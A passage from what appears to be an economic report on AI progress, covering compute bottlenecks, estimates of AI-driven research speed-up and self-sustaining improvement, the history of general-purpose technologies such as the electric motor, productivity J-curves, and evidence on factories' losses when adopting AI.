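growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

These are logarithmic growth rates, so quadrupling counts as twice as fast as doubling. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, a company that quadruples its experiment compute every year makes its methods 3.7 times as efficient each year, while one that only doubles its compute makes them 1.9 times as efficient.

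On this model, better methods would not make up for a shortage of chips, because progress in methods would slow too. If compute growth fell from 5 times a year to 2.5 and methods slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, rather than the sevenfold it would reach if methods kept their pace. Each tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of 14.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

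Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a model's time horizon rises as a power of its effective compute, which makes the growth rate of time horizons proportional to the growth rate of compute. If a company went from quadrupling its compute every year to doubling it, time horizons that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14. To test the assumption, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods are nearly the same within each family. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines but flattened somewhat at the top. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

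They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 rather than 2029, as the old trend implied. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them would come after compute growth slows.

Those dates already look much too late. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September 2026 was about 40 hours, only two doublings short of a working month. For the horizon to take until 2033 to reach a month, the doubling time would have to lengthen from 3.6 months to about three years. Growth in compute alone can't explain the recent pace, because compute would have had to grow about 15-fold a year. Even Anthropic's spending on compute is growing only fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is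 increasing by 4x per year*. Companies must be getting more from each unit of compute than the old trend implied, perhaps through reinforcement learning or research done by AI. Slower compute growth could still reduce the new pace in proportion.

The main model leaves out researchers' labour, which rules out runaway growth from the start. An appendix adds labour, L, with a weight of α (alpha):

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L]

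Even with a weight of 0.67 on labour, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%, only slightly less than before. This is because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year and models also need compute for training. But the calculation counts only human labour. If AI multiplies what each researcher can do, the labour input, L, can grow much faster than the number of staff.

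### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra estimates how much faster methods must be improving if, as METR found, the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they supplied half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the speed-up and AI's part in it. The range could be too low. If methods had supplied only 39% of progress, as the simple account of training implies, they would need to improve 3.6 times as fast.

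The next step is from methods to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute count equally:

pace of better methods ∝ √(L × E)

If AI changes only labour, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times. She regards this as very uncertain, though it is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. She compares a tenfold increase to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

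The equation for new ideas suggests that a doubled pace is harder to keep up than to reach. Suppose that experiment compute quadruples every year and staff grow 1.6-fold. Research effort then grows by √(4 × 1.6), or 2.5-fold, a year. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, ideas also get harder to find 2.5 times as fast, so effort has to grow about tenfold a year to sustain that pace. AI's uplift to labour would have to double every three months to make up the difference. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring and a 12-fold gain in October, or a doubling about every four and a half months. These informal surveys are too rough, however, to show whether the uplift is growing fast enough.

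The answer also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. In the Redwood Research essay on Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, and finds that doubling overall progress takes 5.3 times the labour. He considers labour weights between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible. The requirement falls to 3.7 times at a weight of 0.7 and rises to 21 times at 0.3.

### When labour cannot replace experiments

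These calculations assume that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. Researchers can plan their tests more carefully or run smaller ones, but at some point they may have to try an idea at full scale. A more general formula allows for this:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Cotra's case is σ = 1. With experiment compute at its old trend, the formula gives these requirements:

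| σ | Labour for twice the pace in methods | Labour for 2.5 times | Labour for 3 times | Most that unlimited labour can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 7.7 times | 12 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 5.8 times | 14 times | 42 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Just under 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a case like the second row, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit is far above any speedup companies have seen. At σ = 0.5, however, labour alone could never have doubled Anthropic's overall pace.

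Experiment compute may have risen too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If Anthropic increased research compute in step with AI's uplift, AI itself would account for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%. Tadepalli infers this from incentives rather than from Anthropic's records. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is separate.

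In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what companies had bought. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, so the more easily it can replace labour, the more companies should have shifted their spending towards compute. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

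Their second version counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. Such experiments need more compute as models grow, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. The result is fragile because Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Their second version therefore treats the number of large experiments as nearly constant, although it is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare.

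The choice changes the conditions for runaway progress. If AI could fully replace human researchers and σ were above 1, runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips would require only that λ/β exceed 1. If σ were below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as methods improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Checking the labour estimate against code

The eightfold growth in code at Anthropic offers a partial check on Cotra's figure. Kwa used it to calculate an uplift of about 2.8 for the second quarter of 2026, assuming the new code was as useful as the old. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the uplift falls to about 2. If AI makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate rises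 to 3.2.

With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 would make research on methods 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. The 2.8 estimate is well below Cotra's tenfold uplift, but it is for the spring, and code output rose sharply afterwards. If Anthropic's later figure of 45 times the 2024 level measures the same thing, the same calculation gives an uplift of 6.7.

The later estimate is much less reliable, even if all the code is useful. At eightfold growth, the estimated uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, because the effects of that uncertainty happen to cancel near e², or about 7.4. They no longer cancel at 45-fold growth, where an elasticity of 0.5 between code and other work gives an uplift of 3.7 and an elasticity of 2 gives 12. The code count could therefore support Cotra's tenfold estimate or one less than half as large.

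### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace does not mean that AI progress can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better methods. Progress can accelerate by itself only if this speedup is larger than the slowdown from ideas becoming harder to find.

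Let s be the strength of the loop as a share of the strength it needs. Suppose that growth in staff and chips alone would bring 10 ECI points of progress a year, and that s is 0.5. Those 10 points speed up research enough to bring another 5, which bring another 2.5, and so on, to a total of 20. In general:

pace with the loop = pace without the loop / (1 − s)

The formula assumes that s is constant and that growth has had time to settle. When s is below 1, the loop multiplies the growth that people and chips provide but cannot replace it. At s = 1, the additions never shrink, and progress no longer needs more people or chips.

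Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much smaller shortfall. By their calculation, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and since the launch of coding agents it has raised it by about 9%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The formula puts these estimates on one scale:

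| Estimate | Strength of the loop, s | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too weak | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| Five times too weak | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| AI causes less than half of a doubling | Below 0.33 | Below 1.5 times |
| AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times | 0.41 | 1.7 times |
| 9% per ECI point, with 15% needed | 0.6 | 2.5 times |

If METR is right about AI's part in the acceleration, Naam's estimate, published in September before METR's assessment, is too pessimistic, because a loop as weak as he estimates could have raised the pace by at most about a quarter. But METR's result does not show that he is wrong about runaway growth. A loop half as strong as runaway growth requires would also double the pace while Anthropic kept adding people and chips, as it did all year.

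Cotra expects the loop to get stronger as better AI speeds up researchers more, and she says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She and Naam differ on how much each gain in capability speeds up the search for better methods. Using the 15% threshold, Naam's estimate corresponds to a gain in research productivity of only 1.5% to 3% per ECI point. Cotra's forecast needs the productivity gain per point to rise past the threshold and stay there. Cunningham and colleagues report ample evidence that this gain has been rising, so their 9% does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The gain could also fall again if experiments or human judgement become the bottleneck.

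Lifland and colleagues now forecast that an AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Even if the recent pace continues without accelerating, one of their methods still predicts an AI that good by the end of 2027. Evidence that the loop cannot sustain itself would therefore weaken forecasts of an explosion more than forecasts of very capable AI.

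*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another limit, the time each cycle of improvement takes. Capability can approach infinity by a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new model needs even a few weeks of training, growth can be faster than exponential, but capability cannot become infinite by any finite date.

### The measurements that would settle it

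Research on what would happen once AI did most of the work is also inconclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI has to do more research per chip and also become able to do a larger share of research tasks. If AI only does more research per chip, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace, much as in Amdahl's law. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, it has to spread a fixed number of chips over more of them.

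Each improvement has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which requires a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for research per chip (0.45 to 2.52). The second estimate is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 log points a year, divided by that of research staff, 0.86. This means staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. If staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, the return would be about 2.

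Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the disagreement about σ. Its most useful result is that researchers should next measure how fast efficiency is growing, because knowing this would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Current estimates of that growth range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

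Efficiency growth alone would not settle the disagreement between Naam and Cotra. According to a July research note on METR's website (2026) by two of the Cunningham paper's authors, the most uncertain link in their model is the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic progress. To estimate it, outsiders would need to know how fast each company's methods improve, how much it spends on staff and on each use of compute, and what share of its technical advances come from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now gives the share of research that AI leads and how the company divides its compute. These figures help, but they do not show how much faster the methods improve when the AI gets better.

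Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments would help most. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their results, which would show how far labour can replace experiments. It could also give teams older and newer models with the same compute to measure the effect of model capability directly. Companies' past internal data would help too, but Anthropic removed METR's estimates of its progress in training methods before publication.

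## Why general-purpose technologies need further inventions around them

Even if AI research does not slow, better models do not raise an economy's output by themselves. A model that reads medical scans in seconds will not help a hospital treat more patients if they still wait months for surgery. The hospital would also have to work out how to change its appointments, its software and the way its staff divide their work. Economists have long argued that most of the gains from general-purpose technologies depend on such further inventions, which the users have to make and pay for.

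### Incentives that run both ways

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave this argument its standard form in 1995. In their account, a general-purpose technology spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving, and makes research more productive in the industries that use it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their view that most such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions".

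Improving a general-purpose technology increases the incentive to improve the products that use it, and vice versa. A cheaper chip makes it worthwhile to design a better hearing aid around it. The hearing aid adds to the demand for chips, which gives chip makers more reason to improve them.

The same loop can also stall. Suppose a better AI model would cost $40 million to develop, and hospital software built around it would cost $55 million. Neither is worth anything without the other, but together they are worth $100 million to hospitals, more than their total cost of $95 million, so both projects should go ahead. But if the two companies expect to split the revenue equally, the software company would lose $5 million and will not invest, so the AI developer has no reason to invest either. They could agree on a different split in advance, but it is hard to write a contract for an invention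 that nobody can describe yet.

When a technology has many uses, each industry that buys it helps pay for improvements that benefit all the others, so each would rather wait for someone else to pay. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that markets tend to produce too little innovation, too late, both in the core technology and in its uses.

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models how general-purpose technologies affect growth over time. Each new technology prompts investment in complements but affects the economy only when enough of them are available. Until then, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall.

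### The electric motor

The best-known example is electric power. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economist Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric power had once been just as disappointing, and that factories had taken about forty years to gain much from it.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how those factories worked. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor below the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

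When manufacturers began to use electric motors in 1883, most replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s, some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that they could switch off a department that was not working. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so this reduced total costs by less than 1%.

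The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity and usually cost more to install, but it let engineers arrange machines in the order of production, run cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. By 1901, manufacturers were reporting 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

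Unit drive took another two decades to become common. The table combines Devine's figures with David and Wright's electric share for 1919:

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

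In the twenty years to 1919, as electricity came to supply about half of all factory power, output per hour rose only 28% and output per unit of capital fell 30%. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose 72% and output per unit of capital rose 52%. David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than lucky inventions in a few industries.

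The delay occurred mainly because most manufacturers already had working steam-powered factories, and it did not pay to scrap them. Each industry also needed its own designs. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David on the need for "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers", who could learn the new approach only by building electrified factories.

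Electricity also had to get cheaper. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electricity's real price fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8% a year in the following decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Much of the later decline depended on large central power stations, which were profitable only with many customers, including factories. Cheaper power encouraged factories to electrify, and their demand helped to lower its price, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory would predict.

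David also gives a mathematical reason to expect the largest gains late. Suppose that redesigned factories need a fraction s less labour and capital for each unit of output, and that they produce a share f of all output. The average input per unit of output is then 1 − sf, and productivity grows at this rate:

productivity growth = s × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − sf)

If adoption follows an S-curve, f rises fastest when it reaches 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 53% if s is 0.2, because the denominator keeps shrinking. The electric share passed 50% just before the productivity surge of the 1920s.

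The timing fits, but with s at 0.2, converting every factory would raise productivity by only 25% in total. Manufacturing productivity, counting both labour and capital, rose by 76% in the 1920s alone. Either the redesigned factories did much better than the reports of 1901 suggest, or other changes contributed. David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker. Assembly lines also spread in those years. The case is therefore good evidence that motors needed new factories around them, but weaker evidence of how much the two together raised productivity.

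### The productivity J-curve

David describes a real delay, in which the gains have not yet happened. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) describes a measurement error that can occur in addition to this delay. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends heavily on intangible capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and software knowledge. These assets are useful for years, but accountants and statisticians mostly do not record them.

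A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output a year, ignoring the contribution of its machines. For two years it moves 5% of its workers from production to reorganising the work. In this example, what they create is worth as much as the output they would otherwise have made, and it later brings in a fifth of its value every year.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Output including the reorganisation |
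|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 102 | 102 |

In the first year, the firm makes as much as before, but 5 units of its output are new procedures that nobody counts. Recorded output therefore falls by 5% with the same number of workers, and the firm seems less productive. By the third year, it has built up unrecorded capital worth 10 units, which adds 2 units to yearly output. Recorded output per worker rises by 7.4%, from 0.95 to 1.02. Most of this rise comes from the five workers returning to production, and the rest comes from the unrecorded capital.

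A statistician with complete data would find no change in productivity at any point, because the extra 2 units in the third year are an ordinary return on an earlier investment. If the reorganisation instead added 12 units a year, the other 10 would be a true productivity gain. The recorded figures alone are not enough to separate the return from the gain.

For a whole economy, Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, gives a formula that relates true to measured productivity growth:

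true growth = (1 − η) × measured growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here η (eta) is the share of total output that goes into hidden investment, and the formula assumes that the hidden capital stock grows as fast as ordinary capital. Suppose that η is 5%, true productivity growth is 1% a year and capital grows by 3% a year. While hidden investment is growing by 20% a year, measured productivity growth is only 0.16%. When hidden investment stops growing, measured growth rises to 1.21%, above the true rate. If hidden investment then grows at the same 3% as capital, it settles at 1.05%, close to the true rate. Over time, the error falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

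The size of the error therefore depends on how fast hidden investment is growing as well as on how large it is. Syverson finds that each dollar American companies spend on research and development goes with about another dollar of hidden capital. This hidden capital hardly distorts measured productivity growth, because research and development spending has been steady for decades. Anyone who blames a disappointing productivity figure on hidden investment has to show that it was speeding up at the time.

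The three economists use share prices to estimate what accountants miss. Investors pay for a company's future profits, so a company with valuable hidden assets should be worth more than the capital in its accounts. Earlier research linked each dollar of computer hardware and software to about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. Syverson's calculation uses $10. On this basis, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) put American productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates.

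These estimates depend heavily on how we interpret share prices. A company's market value may exceed its recorded capital because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method could count the excess as hidden capital in either case. This is a particular problem for AI, since investors may be paying for gains that never come.

The J-curve also does not explain why productivity growth slowed in the United States after 2004, as it did in most rich countries. Syverson finds that correcting for hidden investment makes the American slowdown larger, because the official figures missed more growth before 2004 than after.

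### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

How long AI's productivity gains last depends on what kind of invention it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds, each named after an example. The light bulb made nearly all indoor work easier, but once every workplace had one, it brought no further gains. If such an invention raises output per hour by 10% over twenty years, yearly growth is about half a percentage point higher in those years and then returns to its old rate. The dynamo, which generates electricity, is an example of a general-purpose technology. Each new use brings its own gain, and continuing improvements make further uses possible. The microscope is an example of an invention that makes research more productive.

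| Type | Effect on productivity growth | Signs to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | Higher until everyone has it | People do the same tasks faster, in the same jobs and firms |
| Dynamo | Higher for as long as new uses keep coming | Wide adoption, new products and reorganised firms, and a core technology that keeps getting better or cheaper |
| Microscope | Higher for as long as research benefits | Scientists and engineers use AI heavily and make more discoveries for the same effort |

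In a spring 2026 follow-up, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues find signs that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. For the dynamo, they cite programming agents, assistants inside office software, tools that connect AI to robots, and cheaper computing. A $299 graphics chip from 2024 did about 50 times as many calculations per second as a $349 chip from 2007. They call it an open question whether firms will make the organisational changes that AI would need to be a true general-purpose technology.

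Their evidence that AI is a "microscope", a tool that helps people make discoveries, is thinner. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" when talking to investors, but these mentions don't measure discoveries. An index of AI patents rose by half soon after 2018 and has stayed near that level since, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT. Patents in fields closer to generative AI have risen further. Scientists' share of Claude's use is well above their share of jobs, which shows that they find it useful but not that they discover more.

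The equation for new ideas also gives a reason to doubt that a microscope raises growth permanently. Because ideas get harder to find, a single improvement in research tools raises growth only temporarily, though, like a light bulb, it leaves technology at a permanently higher level. Growth can stay higher if the tool keeps improving.

Even a large effect from AI might not raise the overall growth rate. Baily and colleagues point out that earlier digital technologies, including older kinds of AI, already contribute to today's growth and that this contribution may be fading. Generative AI would have to make up for any decline before it could raise the growth rate.

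### The complements that AI needs

People often mean different things when they say AI needs complements. In *AI Needs Its Complements*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi begin with the steam engine. It was too expensive and too poorly fitted to transform Britain until engineers had a machine for boring accurate cylinders, and its wider use depended on better metal for rails and on mechanised factories. For AI, Pearl and Badgi call for investment in power lines, fibre-optic cables, chips and, above all, quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers.

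The paper's case for electricity and cables is straightforward, but its case for quantum computing is speculative. According to the paper, reliable large quantum computers are unlikely before the later part of this decade, and their strengths are in certain optimisation, simulation and code-breaking problems. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and the paper does not estimate how much of that work a quantum computer could take over.

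Nearly everything on their list would make AI more plentiful or more capable. Other writers concentrate on what users need before they can benefit from it. CSIS's *Help Wanted*, from the same think tank, makes the case for people who know the field in which a company wants to use AI. The table sets out the main proposals:

| Complement | What it does for AI | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lets a model use information from every part of a company | Baily and colleagues |
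| Software fitted to the user | Connects a general model to a particular task | David, for earlier computers; Baily and colleagues |
| Redesigned work | Turns faster tasks into more output | Brynjolfsson and colleagues; David |
| Skills | Let people choose good uses and recognise bad results | Brynjolfsson and colleagues; CSIS |
| Law and regulation | Settle who may use AI for what, and who pays for mistakes | David, for new technologies in general |
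| Energy, chips and networks | Let more people run more capable models | CSIS |

David's list for earlier technologies includes new forms of legal property and new regulatory frameworks. The most obvious equivalent for AI is liability rules. If an AI agent approves a loan or a prescription by mistake, the bank or hospital needs to know whether it, the software company or the AI developer must pay. Until that is clear, the bank or hospital may keep a person checking every decision, which removes much of the time saved.

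An energy shortage makes AI more expensive and limits how many people can use it. Companies that lack the skills to use AI, or haven't redesigned work around it, may produce little more even with all the AI they can pay for. More data centres would solve only the energy problem.

### How far the analogy reaches

David warned against treating the electric motor's history as a timetable for later technologies. He found that computers spread through American businesses between 1979 and 1997 at about 26% a year, nearly the same rate at which small electric motors had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914. But he thought the match was probably a coincidence and no basis for predicting how computers would spread in future. He used the history to argue that it was too early to be disappointed, not that a surge was bound to come. American productivity growth picked up in the second half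 of the 1990s, which fits his view but is only one more case.

The cases are also a biased sample, because economists identify general-purpose technologies by looking back at inventions that changed the economy. An invention that needed many complements and never got them would be left out. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen, from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright worried in 1999 that such lists included too many technologies, because history may not be long enough for so many separate revolutions. A disappointing start therefore doesn't indicate whether a technology will later transform the economy.

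Unlike the electric motor, which could not design the factory it needed, AI can do some of the work needed to put it to use, and this could shorten the delay. An AI agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, convert old programs, and draft instructions for staff. Programmers' time used to limit how much of this work companies could afford.

Cheap software might also help companies avoid a mistake that David saw in the history of the personal computer. During the 1980s, general-purpose computers and programs replaced machines built for particular jobs, such as dedicated word processors. Companies used them in the ways that were easiest to organise, so reports looked better but the work behind them stayed much the same. A chat assistant that every employee uses separately could repeat this pattern, which also resembles the way early factories replaced only the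 steam engine. If AI makes custom software cheap enough, a company could instead have programs built around the way its teams work together.

How much time AI saves depends on what else has to happen. Suppose a company needs 24 months to adapt to AI: ten to write software, six to train staff, and eight to agree on new responsibilities and get approval from regulators. If AI cuts the software work to one month and the steps follow one another, the project still takes 15 months. By Amdahl's law, it would take 14 months even if the software could be written instantly. AI could also shorten the training by answering questions as people work, but managers would still have to agree on who loses staff or authority, and regulators would still have to accept the result.

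Some complements also need experience that nobody has yet. Factory architects learned which layouts worked by building factories, and a hospital that reorganises its wards may need a year of results to find out whether patients do better. AI can suggest more designs and analyse the results faster, but it cannot shorten the wait for them. It also cannot recover information that a company never recorded, such as why a customer gets special terms when the only person who knew has left.

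Frequent new models could slow adaptation. David argued that constant changes to computers and programs kept users from settling into efficient routines, and that the time spent learning new systems held back the gains. A company that redesigns a department around one model's weaknesses may find a few months later that the next model does not have them. Waiting can then be sensible, as it was for a manufacturer who expected motors and electricity to get cheaper, but if every company waits, none of them learns how to reorganise.

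An industry can also benefit from AI sooner than its existing companies do, because a new company has no old factory to scrap and can organise its work around AI from the start. Baily and colleagues note that earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among firms that had been highly digital since their founding, and expect these firms to lead again. In software or advertising, such companies could take customers from older ones quickly. New hospitals, banks and power companies need licences, buildings and a lot of money before they can open, so most of the gains in those industries will have to wait until the existing organisations change.

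## Evidence on complementary investment in firms and the economy

Economists have begun to measure the losses existing organisations incur as they adapt to AI. The most detailed evidence comes from American factories, many of which used AI before chatbots existed. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) find that factories became less productive when they adopted AI, and that early adopters later grew faster than other firms. This is a J-curve within individual firms. The dip seems to be largely a real loss, not just unrecorded investment.

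### Early losses in American factories

The researchers helped the US Census Bureau write questions for a 2021 survey, which gave them data on about 28,500 factories. Managers reported how much they relied on AI for six purposes, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of American factories used some AI, but it covered only about 8% of production. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and then to 2021. The effects below are for a rise of one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, in an index of AI use.

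Large, well-run factories adopt more AI, so a simple comparison of factories with more and less AI is misleading. Before the researchers adjusted for size and industry, factories with more AI produced about 10% more. That advantage disappeared after those adjustments. When the researchers also accounted for management and the value of buildings and machinery, factories with more AI were 1.3% less productive.

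Factories may still differ in ways that no survey records. The researchers therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that affects AI use but has no other link to productivity. They chose whether a manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Factories without that barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added was about 6% lower, or 0.064 in logarithms. If expertise affects output only through AI, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of AI:

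effect of AI on output = −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77 in logarithms, or a loss of about 54%

Accounting for capital as well reduces the estimated loss to 44%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 65%. The estimated loss of profit is about $11 million a year, as much as the average factory earns.

These estimates are fragile because dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by 12. If the two groups of factories differed in productivity by 1% for some other reason, the result would shift by about 12 log points. Only 12% of managers named expertise as a barrier, and they may be the ones who had looked into AI most seriously, at factories that were already doing well. The researchers found some evidence against this, since the answer about expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity among small-batch workshops and firms with a single factory.

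Even if the method is sound, the 44% applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These factories had unusually little digital data, so they were likely to struggle. Following the same firms over time gives a better estimate of the typical loss. Between 2012 and 2017, firms that adopted more AI lost about 1.9% of value added, after accounting for their workers and capital.

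### Which firms recovered

From 2017 to 2021, employment grew 0.8% more at firms that had used more AI in 2017, sales grew 0.5% more and sales per worker grew 0.3% more. These gains are small compared with the earlier loss of 1.9%. The gains and the loss are measured differently, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other, but the figures do not show that the average adopter had made up its losses by 2021. They also exclude firms that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The evidence for the earlier loss is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the later gains.

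Younger firms did better in both periods. The researchers fitted formulas in which the effect of AI depends on the logarithm of a firm's age:

effect on value added, 2012 to 2017 = 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age)

effect on growth in sales per worker, 2017 to 2021 = 0.020 − 0.005 × ln(age)

| Age of firm | Value added by 2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0% higher | 1.1% |
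| 10 years | 0.8% higher | 0.8% |
| 25 years | 2.0% lower | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 4.0% lower | none |

These formulas imply that firms younger than about 13 years had no dip. Firms that put more emphasis on new products and markets lost about 1%, compared with 2.5% for the average firm in the same analysis, but a focus on cutting costs did not help.

Older factories seem to have suffered partly because they dropped good management practices. When they adopted AI, fewer of their shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the decline in such practices would cut productivity by about 32%. They put the total loss at older factories at 68%, and conclude that the decline explains roughly half of it. But productivity losses multiply, so it is better to compare their logarithms, which puts the share at about a third. Both losses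 were estimated with the instrumental-variable method and are as fragile as the 44% estimate.

Factories that adopted AI also cut staff, bought robots and built up stocks of half-finished goods, which are real costs of reorganising production. Part of the benefit may also appear elsewhere in the firm. Factories that did not use AI were about 40% more productive if other factories in the same firm used it, again estimated with the instrumental-variable method. Measuring only the adopting factories would therefore overstate the cost to the firm.

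### What executives report about newer AI

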